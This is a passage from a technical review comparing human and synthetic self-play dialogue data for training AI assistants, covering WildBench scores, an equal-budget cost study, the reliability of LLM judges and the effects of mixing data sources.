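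On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, compared with 61.5% for the one trained with the trained user model. In a direct comparison between the two, it won 49.3% of the time, effectively a tie. It beat all three assistants trained with role-playing users, winning 57.3% to 63.0% of the time. WildBench suits this kind of training because both involve writing a single reply to a real conversation. In whole simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the trained user model scored about one to two points higher out of 100.

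This is the study's closest comparison between self-play and human conversations, and it suggests that self-play can match them if the simulated user has learned from enough real users. However, the researchers didn't test the directly trained assistant with people. That assistant also learned from judges' scores on its own replies, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done if it had copied replies from human experts.

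A later experiment found a much smaller benefit from a trained user model. In their work on user models that write private assessments, Naous and colleagues also trained their 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with an ordinary trained user model, which writes none. With an outside judge supplying the reward, the assistant met 40.6% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 39.8% after training with a prompted user. Scores varied by up to 0.7 points between repeated tests, so this difference could be noise. For the same assistant, the corresponding scores from Suh and colleagues were 42.9% with a trained user and 37.8% with a prompted one.

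Both pairs of scores come from simulated users that began with real messages, so the first message can't explain the discrepancy. But Naous and colleagues used simulated users with 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, and rewarded each reply separately instead of scoring the whole conversation. Their smaller user model may have captured less of how people behave. No one has tested which of these differences matters.

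### The same budget spent on people or on models

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data on the same budget in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarising forum posts. Each example contained two replies or summaries, one marked as better. They first trained the models to reproduce the better one, then preference-tuned them on the pair.

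The synthetic helpfulness examples came from self-play dialogues of one to three turns. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family wrote both sides, starting from a randomly chosen persona, and wrote two versions of the last reply. Qwen3-32B compared the two versions 32 times, and the majority vote decided which was better.

Generating the dialogues for the helpfulness set cost about $16, and judging which replies were better cost $1,053. The total comes to about 1 cent for each of the 105,128 finished examples, compared with about 2 cents for each summarisation example.

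Banerjee and colleagues assumed that each human example cost $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. Their conclusions didn't change when they tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but an airline that needs experienced agents to judge replies would probably pay more. The table shows how many helpfulness examples each budget buys.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples |
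|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 76 | about 9,800 |
| 1,000 dollars | 769 | about 98,000 |
| 13,000 dollars | 10,000 | not tested |

An LLM judge compared each trained model's reply with the reply that people had labelled as better in a test set. On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of the budget. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Such replies are easy to count, so a sudden increase is a useful warning, although a steady rate doesn't prove that more training is safe.

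The models hardly improved when trained on up to $1,000 worth of HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, and human data never beat synthetic data at the same cost. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

On summarisation, models trained on human data never matched those trained on synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 worth of human data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse, lowering its win rate from 41% before training to 20% after 230 examples. Qwen needed about 6,000 examples to return to its starting win rate and reached only 53% after 12,000.

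The quality of the human data mattered greatly. Training on SHP, a human dataset with preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores, made all three models worse. Another human dataset, from Anthropic, came from the same collection as the helpfulness test but still did worse than HelpSteer3, for which people compared assistants' replies according to explicit guidelines.

### How far the equal-budget result carries

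The LLM judge is probably the weakest part of this comparison. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so there was little human consensus to compare the judge against.

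Synthetic data may also have had an advantage because a language model had chosen its better replies. If LLM judges share preferences, training on one judge's choices will raise scores from another. Soudani and colleagues warn that training on model-written dialogues and testing with model judges can create a loop that rewards matching the judges' preferences instead of real improvement. However, a preference for long replies doesn't explain the result, because on helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data wrote replies averaging 82 tokens, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3.

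The early plateau may come from using a single small generator. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that further examples from the same model add less and less information, and expect that with a stronger one, performance could level off at a higher point. A stronger generator would be affordable, since writing the dialogues made up only about 1.5% of the cost. Even with a generator that cost 100 times as much, each example would have cost only about 2.5 cents.

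The price of 1 cent also excludes the human work that went into training the generator. The generator's prompts included a sample conversation from the Anthropic dataset, and the researchers filtered its output to match the lengths in that dataset. An airline can use the same generator without paying for that work, but the result doesn't show that a model can teach helpfulness without relying on human work.

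People contributed to HelpSteer3, the human dataset, mainly by choosing between replies, so it wasn't a set of conversations between customers and expert agents. The synthetic dialogues had at most three turns, and the test evaluated only the final reply. A test like the one in *TurnWise*, which compares a model's answers with and without a preceding conversation, could show whether the gains last over more turns.

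### The survey's conclusion about combining the two

Soudani and colleagues (2024, revised for publication in 2026) conclude instead in their survey that synthetic dialogues alone don't train better systems than human dialogues do. They find that combining the two effectively can improve results. They think models still struggle to reproduce the difficulties and nuances of human conversation. They also cite studies in which judges rated synthetic dialogues as highly as the originals or slightly higher, so dialogues can look as good as human ones and still be less useful for training.

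The equal-budget study conflicts less with the survey when the datasets are matched by size. In that study, 100 dollars bought about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness examples and 13,000 dollars bought 10,000 human ones. For Llama and Qwen, the human examples beat the best synthetic result at any budget, so they also beat a synthetic set of about the same size. This agrees with the survey, but the summarisation results do not, because human data did worse than synthetic data even with 10,000 examples.

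The survey also covers many older systems, including some built with language models of fewer than a billion parameters. Newer generators may have narrowed the gap on some tasks. Lambert finds that synthetic data dominates on tasks where models are more reliable than people, which may now include summarising a forum post.

The disagreement about mixing is harder to resolve. Banerjee and colleagues tried mixtures with a total budget of 13,000 dollars, spending between 95% and 99% of it on human data. If α is the share of the budget spent on human data, and c is the cost of an example, the numbers of examples are in the ratio

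n_human / n_synthetic = α/(1 − α) × c_synthetic / c_human

For helpfulness, spending 95% of the budget on human data buys 9,500 human examples and leaves enough for about 64,000 synthetic ones. Spending 99% buys 9,900 and about 13,000. No mixture had a better average result than the better of the two pure datasets. On summarisation, Llama scored between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, below its score with either kind of data alone.

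The mixtures contained nearly as many human examples as the whole budget could buy, so a shortage of human data can't explain these results. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the weaker source may have diluted the stronger one. In *MentalChat16K*, too, training on both kinds of data gave no consistent gain. Both studies combined sources that differed in style and subject, and neither reports training on one source first and then the other, which might have worked better.

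Mixing seems more likely to help when human data is scarce. The survey describes synthetic data as most useful where few human dialogues exist, and a developer with 10,000 human examples needs it less. The earlier experiments also fit this pattern, since synthetic data helped with a small set of real question-answering examples but slightly worsened results with a large set of film dialogues. Keeping human data also stops errors from building up over several generations, a separate benefit that can't be seen in a single training run.

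A little human data may also improve a mostly synthetic training set. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), models trained only on synthetic examples did worse at checking facts and answering questions than models trained on the same number of human ones. But replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results. These tasks have correct answers and aren't conversations, so the effect may be weaker in dialogue.

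Banerjee and colleagues used at least 13% human examples in their helpfulness mixtures, compared with 2.5% in the earlier experiment, and they suggest studying small, targeted additions next. At 1.30 dollars each, 125 human examples would cost an airline about 160 dollars, so it could afford to train its agent with and without them and compare the two.
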